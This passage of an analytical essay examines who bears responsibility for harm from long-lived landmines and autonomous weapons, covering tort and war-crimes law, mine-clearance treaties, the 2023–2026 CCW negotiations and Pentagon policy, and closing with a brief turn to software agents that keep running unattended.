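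A different problem arises when many choices combine to cause the damage. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) doubts that redescribing the outcome will save tracing in cases where people deserve blame for a cumulative effect that they could not foresee at any one time. Wars easily produce such effects. If two hundred platoons each mine one track, a whole province may lose its farmland, though each platoon knows only about its own few mines. A staff officer who reads all two hundred reports could foresee the loss, and so could a ministry that bought the mines by the hundred thousand.

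### Commanders, designers and institutions

Several writers deny that there has to be a responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". A general could sign one for a minefield. Signing might make him more careful, but he will probably have retired or died by the time an injured farmer tries to hold him responsible.

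Miller (2025), writing for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, argues that unpredictable weapons leave no moral responsibility gap, even if they leave a legal one. Landmines support the moral claim, because a commander who knows he cannot predict whom a mine will harm can take that into account and decide not to use it.

Designers often know more than commanders do. A soldier who lays one mine may hope that it never hurts a civilian, but a firm that makes a million long-lived mines can't hope that about all of them. Sparrow would not hold the firm responsible if it had warned the buyer about the danger, which seems right for a dispute between buyer and seller. But a farmer injured by the mine never saw that warning, and selling the mine doesn't change the fact that the firm chose a fuze without a timer.

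*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around AI comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choice, not from the technology itself. Mines are good evidence for this. The US Air Force left Gator missions unrecorded, though nothing about the mine prevented a pilot from writing down the coordinates. Institutions also outlive soldiers, so they can keep maps, pay pensions and answer letters decades later. But some do not last, such as the Khmer Rouge, which mined much of rural Cambodia.

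Blame of this kind rarely leads to a conviction. SIPRI (2022) notes that people who use an autonomous weapon to hit civilians intentionally, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, could be tried for war crimes. Most mine-layers accept a risk of later harm but neither intend it nor know that it will happen. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the International Criminal Court's statute requires both intent and knowledge, and that in the *Katanga* case the court declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harm and accept the risk. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) says that war crimes more generally cover reckless acts as well as intentional ones, so a reckless commander's guilt may depend on which court tries him.

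Prosecutors sometimes rely on superior responsibility, the rule that commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro argues that this rule does not fit autonomous weapons because it presupposes a relationship between people, which is different from control over a weapon. The problem is obvious with a landmine, whose pressure plate commits no crime for which a commander could answer.

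*Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new offence, the negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. Crootof mentions a precedent for punishing negligence in war, a German captain who passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill the enemy wounded. A court in Leipzig convicted him in 1921 of causing death through culpable negligence. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands let their courts try negligent war crimes today. But Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime as a general rule. She argues that because the law of war tolerates some accidental civilian deaths, such a crime would turn every commander into a war criminal, and prosecutors would then bring either no cases or political ones. She also sees no good reason to punish carelessness with only one kind of weapon.

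Her objection is weaker against a narrower offence, such as leaving a minefield without a record. That offence is complete on the day the unit leaves, whether or not anybody later steps on a mine, so it can be tried while the witnesses are still alive. The court also does not have to decide whether a soldier could have foreseen a farmer's injury years later.

### Spring guns

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) suggests looking at the law on landmines for lessons about AI weapons. Some of the relevant law is older and concerns spring guns, which English landowners set against poachers and thieves. A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire tied to its trigger, so that an intruder who trips the wire shoots himself.

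In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a thief had stolen flowers and bulbs from Holbrook's walled tulip garden. Holbrook set a spring gun and put up no notice because he wanted to catch the thief. A nineteen-year-old named Bird climbed the wall in daylight to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and the gun shot him in the leg. The court made Holbrook pay damages. Bird was trespassing, but Holbrook could not lawfully have shot him for that in person, and one of the judges reasoned that he could not do it indirectly either.

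*Katko v Briney* (1971) applied the same idea to a less sympathetic victim. After years of break-ins at an empty Iowa farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed, aimed it to hit an intruder's legs, and ran a wire from it to the bedroom door. About five weeks later, the gun destroyed much of Marvin Katko's lower leg. He had come to take old bottles and jars, and he later pleaded guilty to larceny. A jury still awarded him $30,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the award. An owner could not lawfully shoot a man he found stealing jars from an empty house, so he could not lawfully set up a gun to do it.

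Holbrook was expecting a thief and had never heard of Bird. The judges asked what he could lawfully have done if he had been standing in the garden when the gun went off. If he could not lawfully have fired it himself, he was liable, even though he was elsewhere and knew nothing about the shooting. Neither court therefore needed a theory of derivative responsibility.

The test gives clear answers if we imagine a soldier on the track in place of the mine. He may fire at enemy infantry during the war, but not at the farmer after the ceasefire. If he did shoot the farmer, nobody would accept that he had decided to do so eleven years earlier. The test uses the facts on the day of the injury but still makes the person who set the device answerable for the result, which avoids the dispute over when an attack takes place.

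The comparison is limited because the gun owners were private individuals under national law, they never had a soldier's right to kill, and everybody knew whose gun it was. A mine can also be lawful when it is laid and become unlawful later, a problem neither court had to consider. Parliament came closer to that problem in 1827, after Bird's injury but before the judgment, when it made it a crime to set most spring guns. It left an exception for guns that protected a house between sunset and sunrise, so an owner who relied on it had to disarm his gun every morning.

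### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the strait without Albania's permission and cut 22 moored mines. Britain then took Albania to the International Court of Justice.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It suspected that Yugoslavia had, with Albania's help, but the judges found the evidence too weak. In 1949 they still ruled against Albania, by eleven votes to five. They concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, because the mines were new, Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts could hardly have missed ships laying mines so near the shore. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had time to warn the destroyers, because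 its lookouts had seen them almost two hours before the first explosion.

The judges based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on the principle, which Crootof quotes from the judgment, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania was therefore liable because it knew about the mines and failed to warn of them. The court set compensation at about £844,000, but Albania refused to pay, and the two governments did not settle until the 1990s, for $2 million. The court also ruled that the British minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, so Britain had no right to clear the strait by itself, even though it had lost the sailors.

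This precedent is useful to the farmer, because she does not know who laid her mine either. Her government may have had reports of explosions on the track and told nobody. But the judges refused to infer knowledge from control of the territory alone. A government that has never surveyed a district may know nothing about its mines, and a rule that holds governments responsible only for mines they know about gives them a reason not to look. The Mine Ban Convention partly removes that incentive by requiring each member to make every effort to identify areas with known or *suspected* anti-personnel mines, and to mark, monitor and fence those areas until deminers have cleared them.

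### Who has to clear the mines?

Amended Protocol II makes each side responsible for the mines it has used. Once active hostilities end, each side must without delay clear its mines or maintain them behind a guarded perimeter. This follows the ordinary idea that people should clean up after themselves, but it works badly when the side that laid the mines has lost the territory, because the side now in control may not want enemy engineers there. The side that laid the mines must then provide technical and material help, as far as the other side permits.

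The Mine Ban Convention makes the state that controls mined land responsible for clearing it, whoever laid the mines. Britain cleared the Falkland Islands of mines that Argentine troops had laid in 1982, finishing in 2020 after two extensions of its deadline. The rule gives the job to a state that can reach the mines, and nobody has to settle who laid them. It is also unfair to countries where foreign armies fought each other. Egypt has long complained about this, since British, German and Italian armies left mines in its western desert in the Second World War.

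Each member has ten years from joining to clear its mined land. A state that will miss its deadline can ask the other members for up to ten more years, and can ask again later. ICBL's *Clear mines* says extensions were supposed to be for exceptional cases, such as continuing war or very heavy contamination, but an "alarmingly large number" of states have received them. Fifteen states asked for extensions in 2008, a few months before the first deadlines, and all got them. ICBL thinks several requests would probably have been unnecessary if the states had started earlier or worked more efficiently. It names lack of money as another major reason for the requests.

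Cambodia joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2000 and was due to finish clearing its anti-personnel mines by the beginning of 2010. In December 2025 the other members approved its third extension, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). The new deadline is the end of 2030, which gives Cambodia 31 years instead of the original ten.

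Members had also set a common goal of clearing their mines by 2025. UN News reports that 32 members still had mines that year, seven of them on a massive scale, and that Oman was the first to finish since 2020. "2030 seems to be the new 2025," said Katrin Atkins, a researcher at *Landmine Monitor*. More than half of the affected members reduced their contaminated area in 2024, so work has continued under the extensions. A state that requests an extension has to submit a plan, which the other members examine. If it misses the new deadline too, it usually just requests another extension.

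Much of the money for mine action comes from countries that neither laid the mines nor own the land. According to UN Peacekeeping, Ruth Bottomley, who tracks funding for *Landmine Monitor*, warned that heavy dependence on a few donors, above all the United States, has left the work vulnerable. Donors give the money as aid and don't owe it to anyone, so they can stop paying whenever they like. Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* reports that help for victims makes up only 5% of mine-action funding and fell by almost a quarter in 2024.

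### Four duties that can fall on different people

"Who is responsible for the farmer's injury?" therefore has several correct answers, depending on what she wants from the person responsible.

| What somebody may owe | Who owes it in the farmer's case | What has to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the act | The soldier, the commander or whoever left the mine live | They had a choice and could foresee harm of this kind |
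| A warning | Whoever knows about the mine, above all the government in control of the land | They knew, or must have known |
| Clearance | Her government under the Mine Ban Convention; the army that laid the mine under the 1996 protocol | The mine is there, and the state has joined the treaty |
| Compensation | The state that laid the mine, if laying it was unlawful; otherwise usually nobody | A breach of the law, and proof of who committed it |

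Britain was not to blame for the Argentine mines but still had to clear them. Albania had a duty to warn of mines that it may not have laid. A commander may deserve blame but have no money and no access to the mined track. If clearance has to wait until blame is settled, the mine may stay in the ground for decades.

Compensation is the weakest of the four. The usual starting point is the 1928 judgment in the *Chorzów Factory* case, quoted in Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, which required a state to wipe out the consequences of an illegal act as far as possible. The war treaties of 1907 and 1977 also make states pay when they *violate* the rules. If the commander lawfully mined the track against infantry, there may be no violation, in which case the farmer bears the loss herself.

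### War torts

Crootof wants international law to recognise "war torts" alongside war crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim a remedy, usually money. Criminal law tries to stop certain acts altogether, whereas tort law allows useful but dangerous activities and makes somebody pay for the injuries. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose many accidental injuries to strangers led courts to develop modern tort law.

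Crootof's 2016 proposal covers serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. The state that fields the weapon would pay under strict liability, so the victim would not have to show that anybody was careless. Crootof prefers holding states liable rather than individuals because states choose, buy and deploy the weapons, can afford to pay, and can change their practices if paying becomes expensive. The proposal would probably not have helped the farmer, because it required a violation and Crootof distinguished autonomous weapons from landmines, which only react to preset triggers. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) went much further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

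States may be less opposed to paying than they appear. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had labelled a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States offered the families money within days and agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault. Between 2001 and early 2007 it also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq who had been injured or had lost relatives. Crootof concludes that governments object more to being blamed than to paying, and that a separate word for wrongs without guilt would make it easier for them to pay. But these payments show only that a government may pay when it can choose the timing and amount, and a war torts regime would take that choice away.

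Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that liability close to strict is likely to disturb the balance of powers and interests in the law of armed conflict. A rich army might come to treat civilian deaths as a cost it has already covered. An army might also avoid paying by shifting the risk elsewhere, for example onto its own soldiers. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), by contrast, finds that such policy arguments do not justify the nearly complete immunity states now enjoy. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, would avoid the language of wrongs. They model their plan on an American programme from the Second World War that works like workers' compensation for civilian contractors injured by war. They would extend similar payments to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations.

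All these plans would be harder to apply to old mines than to the Iranian airliner, because everybody knew within hours which ship had fired at the plane. Strict liability would spare the farmer from proving that the commander was careless, but she would still have to prove whose mine it was, perhaps in a district where three armies had fought.

Delay also weakens liability's effect on the army's choices. Suppose, using invented figures, that one anti-vehicle mine in a hundred hits a civilian vehicle after eleven years, and a tribunal awards the family $100,000. If the government discounts future costs at 5% a year, that award is worth about $58,000 on the day it lays the mine, or $585 for each mine laid. Russia put the cost of meeting the proposed standards for these mines at just over $200 per mine, so a government that expected to pay such awards would save money by meeting the standards.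 But if victims can trace only one mine in ten to the state that laid it, the expected cost falls to about $58 per mine, and the government would save money by laying the cheaper, long-lived mine.

Records would help, since registered mines would be harder for a state to disown. States could also pay into a common fund when they buy or lay mines, while their ownership is still known, and pay more for mines that last longer. The farmer could then claim from the fund without identifying the army responsible. At $10 a mine, the nearly 15 million mines that Poland intends to buy would raise about $150 million, almost three times what 5% of the world's mine-action budget for 2025 would provide for victims. But the governments now buying mines would have to agree to the charge, and Poland has just left a treaty so that it could buy them.

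## Which of these limits have states accepted for autonomous weapons?

Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty limits how long an autonomous weapon may stay active, where it may operate or what it may attack. Governments have discussed such limits under the CCW since 2014, and their drafts borrow much from the mine treaties. On 4 September 2026 the governments adopted a first common set of elements by consensus. These elements are not binding, and eleven weeks later the governments left open whether anything binding will follow.

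### From the 2023 report to the December 2025 draft

The CCW expert group's 2023 report mainly concluded that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot be used lawfully. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, calls the report disappointing. He adds that on the last scheduled day the meeting sent observer states, international organisations and campaigners out of the room because Russia insisted on it.

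This conclusion rules out very few weapons, because a weapon passes if it has at least one lawful use. The pressure mine on the track passes easily, because a platoon could lawfully have used it against infantry for a week, behind a guarded fence, and then removed it.

The 2023 report contained early versions of limits like those in the mine treaties. It required states to meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. It also listed steps states should take "when necessary", including limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Each state could judge for itself when a limit was necessary.

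From 2024 the chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked these ideas into a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks. By 18 December 2025 the text was far more specific, but still provisional, because no part was agreed until the whole was. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". This is stricter than the 2023 conclusion because it applies to each use of a weapon, so a mine without a timer could fail the test on an open farm track but pass it behind a guarded fence.

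The draft then listed measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. Most have a counterpart in the law on mines.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Closest mine rule | What the draft left out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Timers, perimeters and advice on triggers | Any maximum |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A 30-day timer with a 120-day backup | A deadline, a failure rate and the duty to have both |
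| Operation inside a defined perimeter | Fenced and guarded minefields | Fences, guards and warning signs |
| Use against military objects only | Fuzes meant to ignore people on foot | A definition of "military objects" |

The words "and/or" make the draft's rule on deactivation weaker than the 1996 protocol's, which required both a timer and a backup. Under the draft, a radio switch alone would have been enough, even for a crew that expected to lose contact with its weapon. The draft also didn't define "timely", much as the 1907 treaty never defined the "limited time" after which moored mines had to become harmless.

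A drone's perimeter also differs from the fence around a minefield, which keeps people away from the weapon and shows them where the danger is. The drone's perimeter is a line in its software that keeps the weapon inside an area, and a farmer who lives there can't see it. The draft called for the line to minimise harm to civilians but did not require anyone to keep them out of the area or tell them about the line.

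A limit on the number of engagements is new for weapons that stay active, since a mine can fire only once. The invented roadside weapon that wrongly engages 1% of civilian vehicles would hit about 18 of them in a year, on average, on a road with five a day. If it had to stop after two engagements, it could hit at most two. It would still be very likely to hit at least one, unless it used both engagements on military vehicles first. So this limit reduces the number of civilian vehicles hit more than the chance of hitting any, and a commander would still need a short time limit to reduce that chance.

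Under one measure, a system must not significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning in real time. A weapon that learns could start attacking things that nobody had in mind when it was launched. No mine poses this danger, because a pressure plate responds to the same weight for as long as it works.

Under another clause, states were to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep only the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

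The December draft had no equivalent of the mine rules on records and clearance. It contained no duty to record where autonomous weapons were left active, to recover them or to tell anyone about them after a ceasefire. It included a request for states to investigate incidents that might involve violations, but an investigation starts only after somebody has been hurt. Most drones run out of fuel or battery within hours, which may explain the omission. The omission would matter more for a weapon that can stay on the ground or the seabed with its sensors on.

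### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under paragraph 25 of the report adopted on 4 September 2026, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in an engagement that "results in loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

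Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts this because components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then list in advance everything that belongs to the weapon, and states may have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon.

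Before the adoption, the chair put on record that the group understood the paragraph to be about what a system can do, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. The history of mines suggests that this was wise, because the words "primarily designed" left a loophole in the 1996 protocol.

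The definition has an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explains this as a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If a crew finds a tank company in a wood and sends munitions that choose among those tanks, the munitions seem to fall outside the definition. The same munitions fall inside it if the crew orders them to attack any tank in the valley, because the system then decides which objects belong to the category.

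This distinction makes sense for an attack that lasts minutes. But the chair's explanation sets no time limit, and a loitering munition may search for hours. In that time the company may leave the wood, and some of its tanks may move into a village. The crew chose the targets, but its information would be out of date by the time the munition struck, like that of the engineers who mined the road for army trucks.

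Whether the farmer's mine is an autonomous weapon remains unsettled. The focus on capability and the inclusion of whole categories of targets both favour counting it as one, but paragraph 25 requires the system to "identify" its target, and a pressure plate may not do that.

### What survived until September

By July 2026 the chair had turned the rolling text into a draft report. It no longer had the clause restricting autonomous weapons to military objects, as the ICRC pointed out in its August working paper. In the December draft, that clause had also contained the defined perimeter. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed the measures still in the draft's paragraph on control, and a perimeter was not among them. Her list has a responsible chain of command; restrictions on scale, type of target,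 time, space and number of engagements; human control over changes to the mission; and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Two days later, on 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft and said he had also removed the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already had, so he cut the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted it. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that weakening it further could make the whole package fail.

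The chair also said that one of the measures on control now essentially used the language of the 2023 report, with some clarification to make it operational. He was probably referring to the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, because the 2023 report had listed them. If so, the group spent three years making these limits more precise and then partly returned to the 2023 wording.

Two statements show some of what remained at the end of the negotiations. At the last formal meeting before the adoption, Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those worded as "must". In the July draft, paragraph 32 covered effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. Turkey also gave its reading of paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, so that measure was still in the text. A week later, the chair told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the adopted elements included prohibitions and a specification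 of how control and human judgement are exercised, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither speaker quoted paragraph 32 or 36 in full or went through the limits one by one, so it is unclear from their statements whether the limits on duration and area kept the draft's wording.

| Limit | 2023 report | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
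|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an attack | No use of weapons incapable of lawful use | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Prohibitions remain, and Turkey described paragraph 32 as a "must" |
| Types of targets, duration and area | Limit "when necessary" | Should limit | In the draft on 1 September; exact final wording unconfirmed |
| Number of engagements | Only "scale" | Should limit | In the draft on 1 September; exact final wording unconfirmed |
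| Changes to the mission by the system | Not listed | Only with human intervention | Kept as paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Not listed | One or the other is enough | In the draft on 1 September; exact final wording unconfirmed |
| Defined perimeter | Not listed | Yes | Missing from Docherty's list of 1 September |
| Military objects only | Not listed | Yes | Cut by July, and the chair announced no return |
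| Manufacture and stockpiling | Not listed | States to refrain if lawful use is impossible | Cut on 3 September |

A small change in word order may also matter. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Docherty had urged states to keep the word "human" linked to both judgement and control. By the end of the week Turkey was speaking of "control and human judgment", and so was the chair afterwards. If the adopted text follows that order, "control" no longer has to be human. A government could then argue that a geofence or a timer controls the weapon and that a person's judgement on the day of the launch is enough. The transcripts come from speech-recognition software, so a single phrase is weak evidence, but both speakers used the same order.

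In *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, Morales (2026) wrote for the Spanish newspaper Público that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but weakened the control over them. The Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped. Human Rights Watch was less critical in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretting that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but concluding that the report was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

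### A ban copied from the mine treaty

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a paragraph that would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording is almost identical to the Mine Ban Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal also covers any system whose target profile otherwise represents a person, so it would apply to a drone that searches a field for people as well as to a device that waits for someone to approach.

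The ICRC's paragraph also goes further than the mine definition because it covers systems "designed or used" in this manner. The Convention used only the word "designed", which left room for argument about Spider and its override switch. Under the ICRC's wording, a soldier who switched on the override would clearly have broken the rule, whatever Spider's engineers had intended.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations. For example, a machine that keeps attacking soldiers who are trying to surrender may in effect deny quarter, which the law forbids. The ICRC also sees a risk that such weapons, if developed, will be used in police work, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It warns that armed groups and criminals may obtain or modify them. Mines give this last fear some support, since improvised mines now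 injure and kill more people than factory-made ones.

A ban of this kind would be simple to state but harder to check than the ban on mines. An inspector can examine a mine's fuze and see what sets it off, but a drone that targets vehicles one day can target people the next if somebody loads a new target profile. The ban would also leave people inside vehicles unprotected. An army facing infantry attacks like those in Ukraine would have to give up a weapon it might badly want.

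Neither the December draft nor the July draft contained a ban on targeting people, probably because the drafts needed consensus. The ICRC wanted rules that add to existing law, while Russia saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions. Supporters of the ban also sought treaty negotiations first and the ban later. Docherty told the group that the ban could wait for the negotiations, and the ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis to start them. On 3 December, after states had declined to promise a treaty, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, made a new call for the ban.

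### How Turkey and Austria accepted the same text

Turkey joined the consensus, but its conditions remove most of what was agreed. In its view, the elements create no new obligations, and each "must" only restates what a state is already bound to do. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it is already bound to less than most other states. It also interpreted the references to control as setting no standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct human control in every phase. It said paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

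A mine would satisfy that last reading. The soldier authorised its location, charge and trigger weight, and the mine operated within those parameters for eleven years. Mission parameters protect the farmer only if they include an end date, and Turkey did not mention one in its statement.

Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same document. It told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result fell well below its expectations. It still wanted a binding protocol based on the elements, and argued that another mandate for mere discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its final week.

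Russia told the same committee that existing law covers weapons with AI, and that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form and method. This resembles Russia's position on anti-vehicle mines twenty years earlier, when it proposed voluntary technical standards.

The United States also prefers existing law, but it has put more work into explaining how that law applies. American diplomats helped draft eleven guiding principles that the group adopted in 2019, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. One principle is that people cannot transfer their responsibility for obeying the law to machines. The Americans have objected when drafts went further. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* records that in 2024 they opposed a paragraph, arguing that its concepts lacked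 consensus and that existing law did not require them. Russia wanted to delete the same paragraph.

A post on the Lieber Institute's site argues that the adopted report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. If so, Russia and the United States conceded little by accepting it. Existing law applied to the commander who mined the track, but lawyers still disagree about whether it covered only the week he had in mind or the mine's whole active life. A text that repeats the law without adding a time limit does not settle that disagreement.

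### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later there were over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that by the conference nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban on weapons that kill without a final human order. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

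The CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot adopt a proposal on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Ziegler lists the United States among the opponents. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both countries. Which of them objected more matters little, because either could have stopped the proposal alone.

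The delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed this as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, because the group may now draft rules, which it could not do in 2023, but states that don't want a treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

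The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Twenty years earlier, the CCW talks on anti-vehicle mines had also won the support of many states and ended without a treaty. Nearly 100 countries want rules on autonomous weapons, not far short of the 122 that signed the Mine Ban Convention in December 1997. They could negotiate outside the CCW, as the governments behind that convention did, but Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

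Such a treaty could contain the ICRC's ban and firm time limits, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out of it, as they have with the mine ban. Their absence may matter more this time. Many of the governments that gave up mines in 1997 thought they could manage without them, but armies are only now learning what autonomous weapons can do, and few will want to give them up while their rivals keep them.

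### The Pentagon's rule on time and area

The United States opposes new treaty rules but has set the clearest official limit on time and area. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in the version of 25 January 2023 cited by Sari (2026), requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues.

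The directive is stronger than the CCW's December draft in one respect, because it requires a weapon to stop once it has exceeded the limits its user intended. Under such a rule, the mine on the track would have had to shut down after about a week, because the commander meant it to stop enemy infantry only until reinforcements arrived, and nobody was there to give it a new order. But the directive does not apply to mines, so the weapon most likely to outlast its commander's intentions is exempt. American mines fall under a separate policy, which presidents have repeatedly reversed.

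The directive's limit also depends entirely on what the commander intends. If he wants a weapon to watch a valley for six months, the limit permits it, even if refugees return during that time, though the law of armed conflict may still forbid it. The 1996 protocol is stricter because its 30-day limit applies to scattered anti-personnel mines regardless of what the commander wants.

Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised defences that protect a base or ship against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. These reviews may do more for civilians than further wording in a UN report, because an official can refuse to let a weapon into service. But the directive that requires them is an internal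 order, which the department can rewrite by itself and people in other countries cannot enforce.

### What armies do in practice

Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons now in use stay within limits of this kind, judging by the ICRC's survey of current practice. Militaries keep to these limits partly because the limits suit their own needs. For example, an anti-missile gun on a ship is most useful at sea with its crew beside it, and the crew doesn't want it to shoot at friendly aircraft.

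Even these limits can fail. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The battery defended a fixed area against a narrow class of targets. Its computer classified the plane as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world. Tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq had would have helped prevent the accident. A rule that only required states to limit the types of targets would not have prevented this mistake, since the battery was already limited to missiles and aircraft that threatened it.

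In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link in the last part of its flight, so many drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack alone. The pilot has just seen the target and makes the last human decision seconds before the strike. Such a drone is much closer to a guided missile than to a mine. But jamming also gives designers a reason to let the drone choose the target itself, and it can then keep searching until its battery runs out.

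A few reports describe weapons that may already have chosen and attacked targets on their own. UN experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, against retreating fighters in 2020. They described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. They did not show that it had chosen a target by itself in a particular attack, or that anyone had died in such an attack. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, activists said that armies had used drones able to strike independently in select instances but had not deployed them widely.

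These reports are hard to confirm. The fuze of a buried pressure mine shows that no operator fired it. But many drones can fly either under a pilot's control or on their own, and the wreck may not show which mode the crew chose, when it launched the drone or how large an area it set. That information is in the control software and mission logs, which belong to the army that carried out the attack.

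## Do the lessons hold for software agents that keep running?

A company that runs a software agent usually holds the logs of what the agent did, much as an army holds its drones' mission logs. Outsiders may learn of a mistake only when the company finds it and tells them. This matters to more people now that private customers can buy agents that keep working while nobody watches.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its personal agents Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases unprompted, through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers who pay $100 a month, and on 2 December it opened them to those who pay $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks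 earlier, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Another dot keeps looking for flats within its owner's budget.

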